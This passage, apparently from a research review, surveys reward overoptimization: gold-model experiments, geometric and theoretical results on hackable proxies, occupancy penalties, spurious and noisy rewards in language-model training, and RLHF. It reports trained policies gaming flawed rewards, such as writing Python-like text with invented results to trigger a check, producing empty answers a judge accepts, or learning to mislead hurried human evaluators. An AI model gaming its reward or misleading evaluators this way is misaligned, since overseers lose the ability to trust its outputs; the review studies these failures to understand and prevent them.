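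In a benchmark where a gold model served as the simulated judge, standard robust optimization, which guards against the worst case, did worse than two common reinforcement learning algorithms with no such protection. Its gold reward peaked at 0.79, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO. The regret method, a milder form of worst-case caution, peaked at 1.43. These results apply only if someone stops each run at the right moment.

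### Differences between a gold model and a person

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that experimenters make the gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate the way human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully. But a large network still differs from a person in ways that can make optimization look safer than it is.

Gao and colleagues mention that reward models are substantially correlated with one another. If a proxy and a gold model make the same mistake, optimizing towards it raises both scores and looks like a real gain. Their sponge riddle suggests how this could happen. Best-of-30,000 sampling returned a statement that a pothole is a structural vulnerability that lets water in and damages vehicles. The gold model scored this at 0.55, higher than "A sponge", so the proxy and the gold model agreed on an answer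 that most people would consider worse.

A more troubling result came from the creative-writing experiment, where 94% of the stories from one of the policies the gold model rated highest began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't penalize sameness across a whole collection, but a reader would soon notice it. When Raychev and colleagues had a different and much larger language model compare stories from the two kinds of training, it picked the story from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. The advantage of the verdict-only judges may therefore be partly specific to this gold model, which was itself a verdict-only judge from the same family of models.

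In other respects, the experiments may overstate the danger of optimization. Many of the proxies were tiny. One had 12 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than the judges in the 2026 experiments, and the gold score peaked later with larger proxies. Companies can also afford more comparisons than Wolf and colleagues used. These studies are therefore a poor guide to where the peak lies for a deployed chatbot. The direction of the effects is more reliable, because better proxies delayed the peak across different gold models, policies and training methods.

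The weakness of the policies is harder to correct for. None of the policies that Gao, Wolf, Raychev and their colleagues trained had more than 8 billion parameters. The policies only wrote answers for a judge to score, and could not inspect the judge or change what it saw. Even within this range, the evidence about the effect of policy size is mixed. In the 2022 experiment, the larger policy peaked at the same divergence as the smaller one. In the creative-writing experiment, with a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the two smallest policies peaked at about step 460, near the end of the run. The policy with 4 billion parameters peaked around step 320 and the one with 8 billion around step 130.

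The largest policy also reached the highest peak, so more capability brought both a larger gain and an earlier decline. Steps and nats measure different things, and a larger model may learn more per step. But a developer who used the smaller policies to decide how long to train the largest one would have trained it more than twice as long as was useful.

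## Simulated decision problems: how often maximizing a proxy backfires

In a small simulated decision problem, researchers can specify the true reward, find the best policy for any proxy and calculate exactly how much true reward that policy achieves. Experiments with chatbots can only approximate the true goal, and they rarely maximize the proxy fully. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) used the simulated approach on a large number of randomly generated problems. In 19.3% of them, true reward rose and then fell as optimization of the proxy increased.

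### Random problems with random rewards

Each problem has a set of states, a few actions, and rules for where each action leads. The researchers used four kinds:

- grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with exits in two opposite corners
- grids with a cliff along the bottom edge, where an agent that walks beside the cliff may slip and fall
- problems with 2 to 512 states and randomly drawn transition probabilities
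- branching trees in which half the endpoints finish the task and the rest lead back to the start.

For each problem, the researchers drew two random reward functions, R₀ and R₁. R₀ was the true reward. The proxies were ten mixtures of the form (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁, ranging from close copies of the true reward to something nearly independent of it. They then raised the optimization pressure in steps, from an almost random policy to almost the best policy for the proxy. They did this in two ways. One adds a bonus for random behaviour and gradually shrinks it, and the other makes actions with a higher long-run proxy value increasingly likely. Each of the 30,400 data points follows one proxy through the whole range of pressure. Because the proxies come in groups of ten, the points are not independent.

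Both sides of the debate can cite this result. True reward fell in about one case in five, even though nobody built traps into these problems and the agents couldn't deceive or tamper with anything. In the other cases it didn't fall, even though many of the proxies were poor and the optimizer maximized them almost completely. Most of the falls also seem to have been small. Karwowski and colleagues fitted lines to the results of follow-up experiments on random problems, and these lines give an average fall of roughly 0.5% to 3% of the gap between the worst and best policies.

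The 80.7% without a fall includes shortfalls and plateaus, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. The split also depends on which proxies the researchers included. Falls were larger and started at lower optimization pressure when the proxy was further from the true reward. They were also slightly larger for agents that gave more weight to the future. The number of states made no significant difference.

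Random rewards also differ from learned ones. Dividing the mixture by 1 − t gives R₀ + [t/(1 − t)]R₁, so the proxy is the true reward plus unrelated noise that is about as large in familiar states as in unusual ones. A learned reward model is most accurate near its training data, so its errors grow as an optimizer moves away from that data. It may also consistently overrate a particular kind of bad output. In these respects, the experiment probably makes proxies look safer than they are. But random rewards lack most of the structure that skeptics rely on, since the reward in one state is little guide to the reward in the next, whereas the things people value often rise together. The 19.3% is therefore not an estimate of how often training a chatbot would backfire.

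### Corners, walls and angles

The results have a geometric explanation. A policy's *occupancy* is a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Its expected reward is found by multiplying each frequency by the reward for that action in that state, then adding the products. The possible occupancies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomize. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the best policy is at the corner furthest in that direction.

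Suppose a delivery company's robot receives equal numbers of urgent and routine jobs. It accepts a share x of the urgent ones and a share y of the routine ones, so its possible policies form a square. An urgent delivery is worth 3 and a routine one is worth 1, which makes the true reward 3x + y. The proxy reward is 3x − y because it exaggerates wear and tear. The directions of the two rewards, (3, 1) and (3, −1), are 36.9° apart.

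If the robot starts by accepting half of each and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, it passes through these points:

| | Urgent jobs accepted | Routine jobs accepted | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Edge of the square | 100% | 33% | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| Best policy for the proxy | 100% | 0% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At first, the robot gains more true reward by accepting more urgent jobs than it loses by refusing routine ones. Once it accepts every urgent job, it can raise the proxy only by refusing routine ones, so true reward falls. The final policy is still better than the starting one, but worse than the best policy, which accepts every job and earns 4.

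If the company adjusts the proxy's score for a routine job but keeps it positive, the best policy for the proxy accepts every job, so maximizing the proxy also maximizes true reward. If the score drops below zero, the best policy for the proxy switches to refusing all routine jobs. This switch happens when the proxy is 18.4° from the true reward. A proxy that overvalues routine jobs can be up to 71.6° off before its best policy changes. The harm therefore depends on the direction of the error as well as its size.

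Larger problems have many more walls, and the optimizer changes direction each time it hits one. True reward can start to fall at a wall only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line pointing straight out of the wall. Karwowski and colleagues show that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path of steepest ascent, so a fall in true reward becomes more likely as optimization continues.

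This picture partly supports the skeptics. A proxy with a small enough error leads to the right corner even when fully optimized. But a problem with 512 states and 4 actions can have about 10³⁰⁸ corners, so a very small error may be enough to move the optimum. However, neighbouring corners may be almost equally good, which could explain why larger problems didn't produce larger falls.

### Stopping before a possible fall

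The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose developers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. They should stop when

(proxy gain of the next step) / (distance moved in that step) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction vector).

Before that point, no true reward within θ of the proxy can fall, but the next step beyond it is so poorly aligned with the proxy that at least one such reward would.

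In the robot example, the proxy's direction vector has length √10, or 3.16. The robot gains 3.16 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 1 on the second. With θ = 36.9°, the threshold is 0.6 × 3.16, or 1.90, so the robot stops at the edge of the square, with a true reward of 3.33. If the company wrongly believed the angle was at most 18°, the threshold would be 0.98, so the robot would continue and its true reward would fall to 3.

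The rule therefore requires a reliable upper bound on the proxy's error. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that developers could estimate it from the amount of training data or from expert judgments of the true reward. Developers also need to know the policy's occupancy, which in a large environment they would have to estimate from sample runs.

Even when the bound is correct, the rule can stop a run too early. Suppose routine deliveries lose the company 2 each. The proxy is then only 15.3° from the true reward, so the bound of 36.9° still holds. But stopping at the edge leaves true reward at 2.33, when continuing would have raised it to 3. This can happen because the rule guards against every true reward that the bound allows, even though most of them may still be rising when it stops the run.

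In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but the average loss of true reward was about 10% in the problems with random transitions and 44% in the cliff grids. These averages include runs where stopping early helped, so full optimization did better on average. The losses were uneven, with a median of only about 0.1% in the random problems. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. They also describe a variant in which developers get a better estimate of the true reward at the stopping point and then continue optimizing. This variant reaches the best policy if the error in those estimates shrinks to zero.

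### Why no proxy is safe over all policies

The stopping rule protects a single path of optimization. A stricter guarantee would cover every possible change of policy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks some policy above another that has a higher true reward. They proved that over the set of all policies, including randomized ones, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or unless the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value.

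Suppose the robot has a very accurate proxy, 3x + 0.9y, which is less than 2° from the true reward. If the robot accepts 10 percentage points more of the urgent jobs and 32 points fewer of the routine ones, the proxy rises by 0.012 and true reward falls by 0.02. Whenever two reward directions differ, some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. The proof applies to any set of policies that contains an open region, because such a region leaves room for that change. Considering only policies that score almost as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, therefore doesn't rule out the problem.

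The result may not apply to a finite set of policies, because there are gaps between the policies. Suppose the robot must either accept all jobs of a given type or refuse them all. The four policies then have true rewards of 4, 3, 1 and 0. A proxy that counts only urgent deliveries scores them 3, 3, 0 and 0. It misses some differences in true reward but never reverses one. Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy of this kind always exists for a finite set, although their original statement needed a correction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the policies' occupancies must not all lie on one line. On a line, a reward that isn't constant can only produce one ordering or its reverse, so a proxy can't miss only some of the differences.

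Even when a safe proxy exists, a particular proxy may be unsafe. In another example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot chooses which of three equally valuable rooms to clean. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe, but one that counts only the attic is unsafe because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. Here, a proxy can safely omit rooms only if the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room it counts.

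The theorem is compatible with the skeptical claim, which concerns only the policies that an optimizer passes through. The proxy 3x + 0.9y is hackable, but steepest ascent on it raises the robot's true reward from 2 to 3.65 and then to the maximum of 4. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking, and that policies that score low on the proxy but have high true reward are less worrying because an optimizer is unlikely to find them. But their result means that an imperfect proxy can't guarantee the absence of hacking without limits on the policies or the optimization.

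### Proxies that are accurate on ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a definition closer to how people choose proxies. They start with a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving or a chatbot before optimization. A proxy qualifies if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that this policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leaves true reward lower than it was under the base policy, so a case where true reward rises and then falls doesn't count if it ends above that level.

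Learned reward models can easily meet this definition. If a model's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward on that behaviour is at least 1 − ε. The definition doesn't limit errors in situations the base policy never reaches.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. Let ΔU and ΔV be the changes in average proxy and true reward, and let σ_U and σ_V be their standard deviations under the base policy. Then

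ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [ΔU/σ_U − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's occupancy has moved from the base policy's. It equals the new frequency of each state-action pair divided by the old one, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. The bound applies only if every state-action pair that occurs under the new policy also occurs under the base policy.

In the best-of-n example where one answer in a hundred has a high-scoring quirk, the proxy's correlation with quality is 0.92, and 49% of the chatbot's ordinary answers are good. At n = 6, the bound guarantees at least 83% good answers, and the actual figure is 93%. At n = 64, it guarantees 52.5%, and the actual figure is 52.6%. By n = 100, it no longer guarantees any improvement, and the share of good answers has dropped to 37%.

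The bound can also be far below the actual gain. If proxy and true reward were jointly normal with the same correlation, best-of-64 would raise true reward by about 2.2 standard deviations, but the bound would guarantee only 0.2. Correlation on ordinary behaviour can't distinguish these two proxies, so a guarantee based on it has to hold for the worse one.

Subtracting a penalty for χ² from the proxy turns the bound into a training method. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in three simulations that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had used to study how more capable agents exploit flawed rewards:

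- In the traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is lower total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed.
- In the pandemic simulation, the policy sets the level of lockdown restrictions. The proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- In the glucose simulation, the policy gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward reflects their health, and the proxy gives priority to reducing the cost of insulin.

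In all three, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, and values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
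| Proxy with best occupancy penalty | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Optimizing the proxies without a penalty led to very bad outcomes. In the traffic simulation, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move quickly while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The losses were much larger than the typical fall in the random problems, but they don't show how common such losses are, because earlier work had already identified all three simulations as cases of reward hacking. The proxies are also simple hand-written measures, so the results are weaker evidence about rich ones.

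With an occupancy penalty, the same proxies led to real improvements. The best version achieved about 85% of the gain available from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulations, but only about 21% in the pandemic simulation. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer usually couldn't measure.

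The usual KL penalty on actions prevented the worst losses in the pandemic simulation but brought no real improvement over the base policy. In the glucose simulation, true reward ended slightly below the base policy's. Giving slightly less insulin at each step is a small change in actions, but over time it takes patients far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this general type, based only on differences in actions, can guarantee an improvement in every environment. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ for agents that act over many steps in an environment that their actions change.

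## Training language models on wrong rewards

A wrong score can mislead training only if it changes which outputs become more likely, and many wrong scores barely do. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) classify reward errors by their effect on the true reward during training. Harmful errors lower the true reward or delay its growth, benign errors make almost no difference, and beneficial errors make it rise faster than training on the true reward itself would.

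### How an output gains probability

The analysis covers *policy gradient* methods, the kind of reinforcement learning that most developers of language models use. These methods repeatedly nudge the model in the direction that raises its average proxy reward fastest. The model assigns each output a number called a logit, and the output's probability is proportional to exp(logit). An output's *advantage* is its proxy reward minus the policy's current average. In the simplest case, where different outputs have no features in common, the logit of an output y changes at the rate

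(probability of y) × (advantage of y).

Suppose a chatbot gives an excellent answer (reward 1) 1% of the time, a passable answer (reward 0.8) 20% of the time and a bad answer (reward −1) the rest of the time. The average reward is −0.62, so the excellent answer has an advantage of 1.62 and the passable one 1.42. Each answer's logit rises at a rate proportional to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.016 for the excellent answer and 0.284 for the passable one. The passable answer's logit therefore rises more than 17 times as fast, despite its lower reward.

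An output that scores below the average has a negative advantage and loses probability. Training moves away from a bad answer whether the proxy scores it −1 or −0.7, so the difference hardly matters. The average proxy reward never falls in this idealized setting, so an output that starts below it stays below it. But if the proxy scores the best available output below the average, training moves away from what the developer wanted. And if outputs do share features, a low-scoring output can still become more common because it resembles high-scoring ones.

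### The guarantee for rare outputs

Errors on very rare outputs are also benign, because a tiny probability makes the product tiny. Shang and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on every output outside some set Z. Train one policy on each reward, from the same starting point, for a time T. The probabilities that the two policies give to any group of outputs will differ by at most e throughout, provided that Z starts with a total probability of at most

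2e / (D·exp(10·B²·T)).

Here D is the largest reward error, B is the length of the longest feature vector, and T is roughly the number of training steps times the step size. The table uses B = 1, D = 2 and e = 0.01. For comparison, the last column shows how much a policy learns in the same time on a very easy problem, where two unrelated outputs start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and −1.

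| Training time T | Largest allowed starting probability of Z | Probability of the better of two outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 72% |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 83% |
| 10 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 97% |

The guarantee requires wrongly scored outputs to make up, in total, less than one in 2.2 million answers at T = 1 and less than one in 49 billion at T = 2. Once the policy has thoroughly learned the easy problem, the guarantee covers only outputs that would never occur anyway.

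The formula is far too pessimistic when outputs share no features. In the two-output problem, a top-scoring output that starts with a probability of one in a million needs a training time of about 250,000 to reach 50%. But outputs of a real language model share features. An answer that cites an invented study looks much like one that cites a real study, so rewarding real citations can also make invented ones more common. The probability of a rare output can then grow exponentially without anyone sampling it, which is why the bound shrinks so quickly with T.

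A more serious limitation for rich proxies is that Z must contain every output with a wrong score. A learned reward model gets nearly every score at least slightly wrong, so Z would include almost everything the chatbot writes. The guarantee is suited to an automatic check that is exact on ordinary outputs and wrong on a few strange ones.

Sampling gives real training some extra protection, because a run that draws 100,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of producing a one-in-a-million output, unless that output becomes more common during training.

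### Errors that speed learning up or slow it down

In the chatbot example, training on the true reward initially concentrates the policy on the passable answer. As that answer's probability approaches 100%, the average reward approaches 0.8 and the passable answer's advantage disappears. The excellent answer still has an advantage of 0.2, but it has become so rare that its logit barely changes, and training stalls.

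Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives the passable answer a reward of −1. The average reward falls to −0.98, so the excellent answer has an advantage of 1.98 and the passable answer has a slightly negative one. The policy then moves straight towards the excellent answer. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best output starts out rare enough. In simulations with the same three reward levels, the stall also lasted longer when the best output started out rarer.

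The proof is less informative about how many times faster training is with the wrong reward. If the best output starts with probability p, the proof shows that training time is at least on the order of p^(−14/13) with the true reward and at most on the order of 1/p with the wrong one. For p of one in a million, these bounds differ by a factor of only about 3, ignoring constants. Training is very slow with either reward, so even a modest ratio means a large difference in time. The stall also depends on how the features of the passable and excellent answers are related. If they are similar enough, learning one answer helps with the other, and if they are opposed, the policy may never reach the excellent answer.

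The same mechanism makes some errors harmful even though they never lead to hacking. If the proxy ranks the best answer highest but gives a common bad answer a middling score, the policy can keep producing the bad answer for a while before it switches to the best one. In the usual case of reward hacking, the proxy scores the bad answer above the best one, so training doesn't push the policy to switch.

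Shang and colleagues tested the effect of partial credit on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Each prompt came with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the response met, and the other gave 1 only for meeting both. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the starting rates were similar, both rewards tended to work. In some cases partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so developers can't just avoid partial credit.

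These results are evidence against judging a proxy only by how closely it matches the true reward. They give less support to the view that errors will be mild. An error helps only if it lowers the score of a common, mediocre output without lowering the score of the best one, and there is no reason to expect a reward model's mistakes to do this. A developer who knew which outputs were mediocre could lower their scores on purpose.

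### Predicting which reward model will work

If some errors do more harm than others, a test that accounts for this should predict training results better than *ranking accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which a reward model scores the preferred answer highest. Shang and colleagues proposed a harm-aware version that does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answer scores below the average of the policy's own answers. For example, if that average is 0.5 and the better answer scores 0.1, the ranking is an error if the worse answer scores 0.7 but not if it scores 0.3.

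Each of four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, was trained three times on each of 13 reward models. Another reward model supplied the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with the gain in gold reward than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually lost less of the possible gain. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on a public benchmark was much less predictive than accuracy on examples from the training set.

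They also tried giving less weight to comparisons between improbable answers, which did not consistently help. This is only weak evidence against the claim that errors on rare outputs are benign. To avoid penalizing long answers, they took the nth root of the probability of an answer with n tokens, so for two answers of 200 tokens each, a millionfold difference in probability changes the weight by only 7%.

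Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes a simple policy, a single prompt and exact gradients, and does not cover multi-turn conversations. They also suggest that rankings may contain too little information about the true reward for any version of ranking accuracy to predict results well.

### Rewards flipped at random

Mathematics is convenient for studying wrong rewards because a program can check final answers against a key, and experimenters can then corrupt the result. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 problems. For a random share of the problems, they reversed the reward for every answer, so wrong answers earned 1 and right ones earned 0.

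When a language model was trained with correct rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to 75.85%. When the rewards were reversed for 40% of questions, accuracy still peaked at 72.02%. Training failed only when they were reversed for 50% of questions, because the reward then carried no information about whether an answer was correct.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. With 40% of rewards reversed, a right answer earns 0.6 on average and a wrong one earns 0.4. The gap is a fifth of its normal size but still points the right way. In general, the gap is

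J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected).

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues analysed mathematically when such noise slows learning and when it reverses it. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the analysis predicts learning when J is positive, aimless drift when J is zero and collapse when J is negative.

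Training can fail even when J is positive. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same experiment with only 30% of rewards reversed, when J was 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning. Lv and colleagues also expected errors on individual answers to do less harm than errors on whole questions, but Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found the opposite in code generation. Reversing the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups of answers lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing them for 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, which used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending partly on the model.

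Lv and colleagues also ran an experiment with learned reward models, which are closer to rich proxies. They trained chatbots on open-ended questions using reward models that predicted human preferences with 85%, 75% and 65% accuracy. When GPT-4o compared the results on 200 questions, the chatbot trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model only 4 percentage points more often than it lost. The 65% model gave much worse results. This supports the skeptics over 200 training steps. But the reward models came from the same training run, so they probably shared many flaws, and comparing two chatbots with the same flaws would not reveal them.

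Another of their rewards did not depend on correctness. The model received 0.025 each time it used one of 40 phrases common in good reasoning, such as "First I need to", up to a total of 1, with a penalty for repetition. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, nearly as high as when 40% of rewards were reversed, then declined as the model kept revisiting its own reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer. This crude proxy still raised accuracy by about 65 points before the decline, which suggests that most of the improvement required very little information about which answers were right.

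### Rewards with no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) took this further by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on randomly assigned rewards. The table shows the gains they reported on MATH-500 for several kinds of reward.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
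| Agreement with an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards should push the model in no particular direction. Shao and colleagues traced the effect to *clipping*, a rule that limits how far a single update can change the policy. They argue that the limit acts unevenly and so strengthens habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in a style that resembles computer code, which helps it solve problems.

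The gains depended heavily on the model. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under the same training, and that even Qwen's gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 competition. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baseline scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results and argued that the baselines were too low. The original team's follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reported that a meaningless prompt raised the same model's score by 19.4% over the default prompt, with no training. Much of the apparent learning may therefore reflect ability that the model already had but the original test failed to bring out.

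*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) raised the possibility that the model had seen the test problems during training. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.60% of the time, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B, according to Gupta and Joshi. The researchers then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, random rewards gave unstable results, and inverted rewards caused a rapid collapse in performance.

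*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes parts of both explanations. It found that the clipping effect was too small to act as a learning signal, and that random rewards also produced gains in models outside the Qwen family. It also argues that its training problems did not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's training data, but this doesn't settle the matter because the evidence of memorisation concerned the test problems.

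*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on a single model family. In one experiment, the researchers gave an OLMo-2 model prompts made of random tokens and rewarded its responses by coin toss. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also told the model to solve a maths problem. The researchers suggest that the prompt draws out a useful behaviour the model can already produce, and that some random updates happen to reinforce it.

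Whichever explanation is right, a higher benchmark score after training is weak evidence that the reward was a good proxy. A developer needs to know how much the same model would have gained from random rewards or a better prompt. The problem affects much of this literature, since 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

### Errors that training can learn

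A policy can't learn to exploit random errors in its reward. If a check accepts wrong answers at random half the time, every wrong answer has the same expected reward, and a right answer has a higher one. A systematic error depends on the output, so the policy can learn to produce outputs that trigger it.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error on sums with several decimal numbers. Their check was exact apart from the errors they added, and they trained each model for 500 steps. The table shows the percentage of new problems each model solved in a single attempt.

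| Error in the check | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

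Random errors did fairly little harm, although OLMo lost more than 13 points when the check rejected half of its right answers. Under the "Certainly" rule, performance plateaued. The models learned to begin with that word and then reasoned normally, but once nearly every response earned the reward, they had little left to learn from. Under the "python" rule, performance collapsed because the models learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result.

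The advantage explains why a flaw's reliability matters. At the start, the average reward is about 0.2, so a response that always earns 1 has an advantage of 0.8, whether or not it is right. If the "python" rule applies half the time, wrong responses containing the word earn 0.5 on average, and their average advantage becomes negative once the policy's average reward passes 0.5. In the experiments, the rule barely slowed training when it applied half the time. At 80%, it delayed training substantially but no longer caused a complete collapse.

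Starting frequency also mattered, as Shang and colleagues' analysis predicts. Egashira and colleagues repeated the OLMo experiment with different three-word trigger phrases. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" were about equally associated with wrong answers, but the first appeared in 12.8% of initial responses and the second in 5.9%. Rewarding the first reduced final accuracy to 2%, while rewarding the second left it at 89%. In this case, a starting frequency of 5.9% was low enough for the flaw to do almost no harm, although the guarantee at T = 1 allows a frequency of at most one in 2.2 million.

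Rarity did not protect against every trigger. "Add the first" appeared in only 5.1% of responses, but these tended to be correct, so training on correct answers also made the phrase more common. Accuracy then levelled off at 72%. Rewarding real citations could similarly make invented ones more common.

The overall error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. Egashira and colleagues removed half of the error by accepting near misses on only one side of the right value, but the result was worse. The policy could now gain by consistently guessing too high or too low.

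A learned reward model's errors are systematic in this sense, because the score depends on the text of the answer. Raters' random mistakes can average out during training, but the trained reward model makes the same error each time it scores the same answer. The experiments with 40% of rewards reversed therefore tested a kind of error that a rich proxy mostly doesn't have.

Many systematic errors still do limited damage because the policy cannot trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhu and Kang, who replaced correct reference answers with the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. By contrast, when Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a language model judge that tended to reward the openings of arguments, 94% of the policy's outputs came to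 consist only of the words "Thought Process:".

Luck can also determine whether a policy finds such a flaw. Li, Wu and Liu trained a policy on mathematics problems ten times, using a judge that output only yes or no. Five of the runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. A developer who ran the training only once could easily have concluded that the judge was safe.

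More training helps average out random errors, but it also gives a policy more chances to find a systematic one. Egashira and colleagues tested whether an occasional exact check would help. With the check on every tenth step, policies mostly improved later instead of plateauing. Preventing the "python" collapse required the check on every second step, and the policies usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

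## Human approval as the proxy

An experimenter with a gold model or an answer key can see when a proxy stops tracking the goal. A company that sells a chatbot has neither for most questions, so it asks people whether they approve of the answers. Approval is also a proxy, because people can like an answer that is wrong or bad for them. Training can therefore make the answers worse even if the reward model predicts approval perfectly.

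### The early assistants

The first results were good. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate and ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI then used the rankings for RLHF.

Contractors tested the result by comparing answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time (±4) when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

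Part of that gain came from imitation. InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons with a model trained only on the example answers, which is a better measure of what optimizing the reward model added. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so the model had not just learned the quirks of the people who trained it.

Some tests depended less on human approval. In tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, the share with made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. It did not do significantly better on tests of bias, and the training lowered scores on some standard tests of reading and translation. OpenAI greatly reduced those losses by mixing ordinary text prediction into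 the training.

OpenAI found that even a small amount of optimization, best-of-4 sampling, significantly increased people's preference for WebGPT's answers.

This is what skeptics would expect from a rich proxy under moderate optimization. But many of GPT-3's faults were easy for raters to see. It often failed to follow the instruction at all. Once a model follows instructions well, raters can miss a larger share of its remaining mistakes, so approval's success in 2022 is weaker evidence that it will work for training better models.

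### Evaluators with a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared people's verdicts with the correct answers, before and after training on a proxy for human approval. They used two tasks:

- In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was right.
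- In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and they could write tests and run the program.

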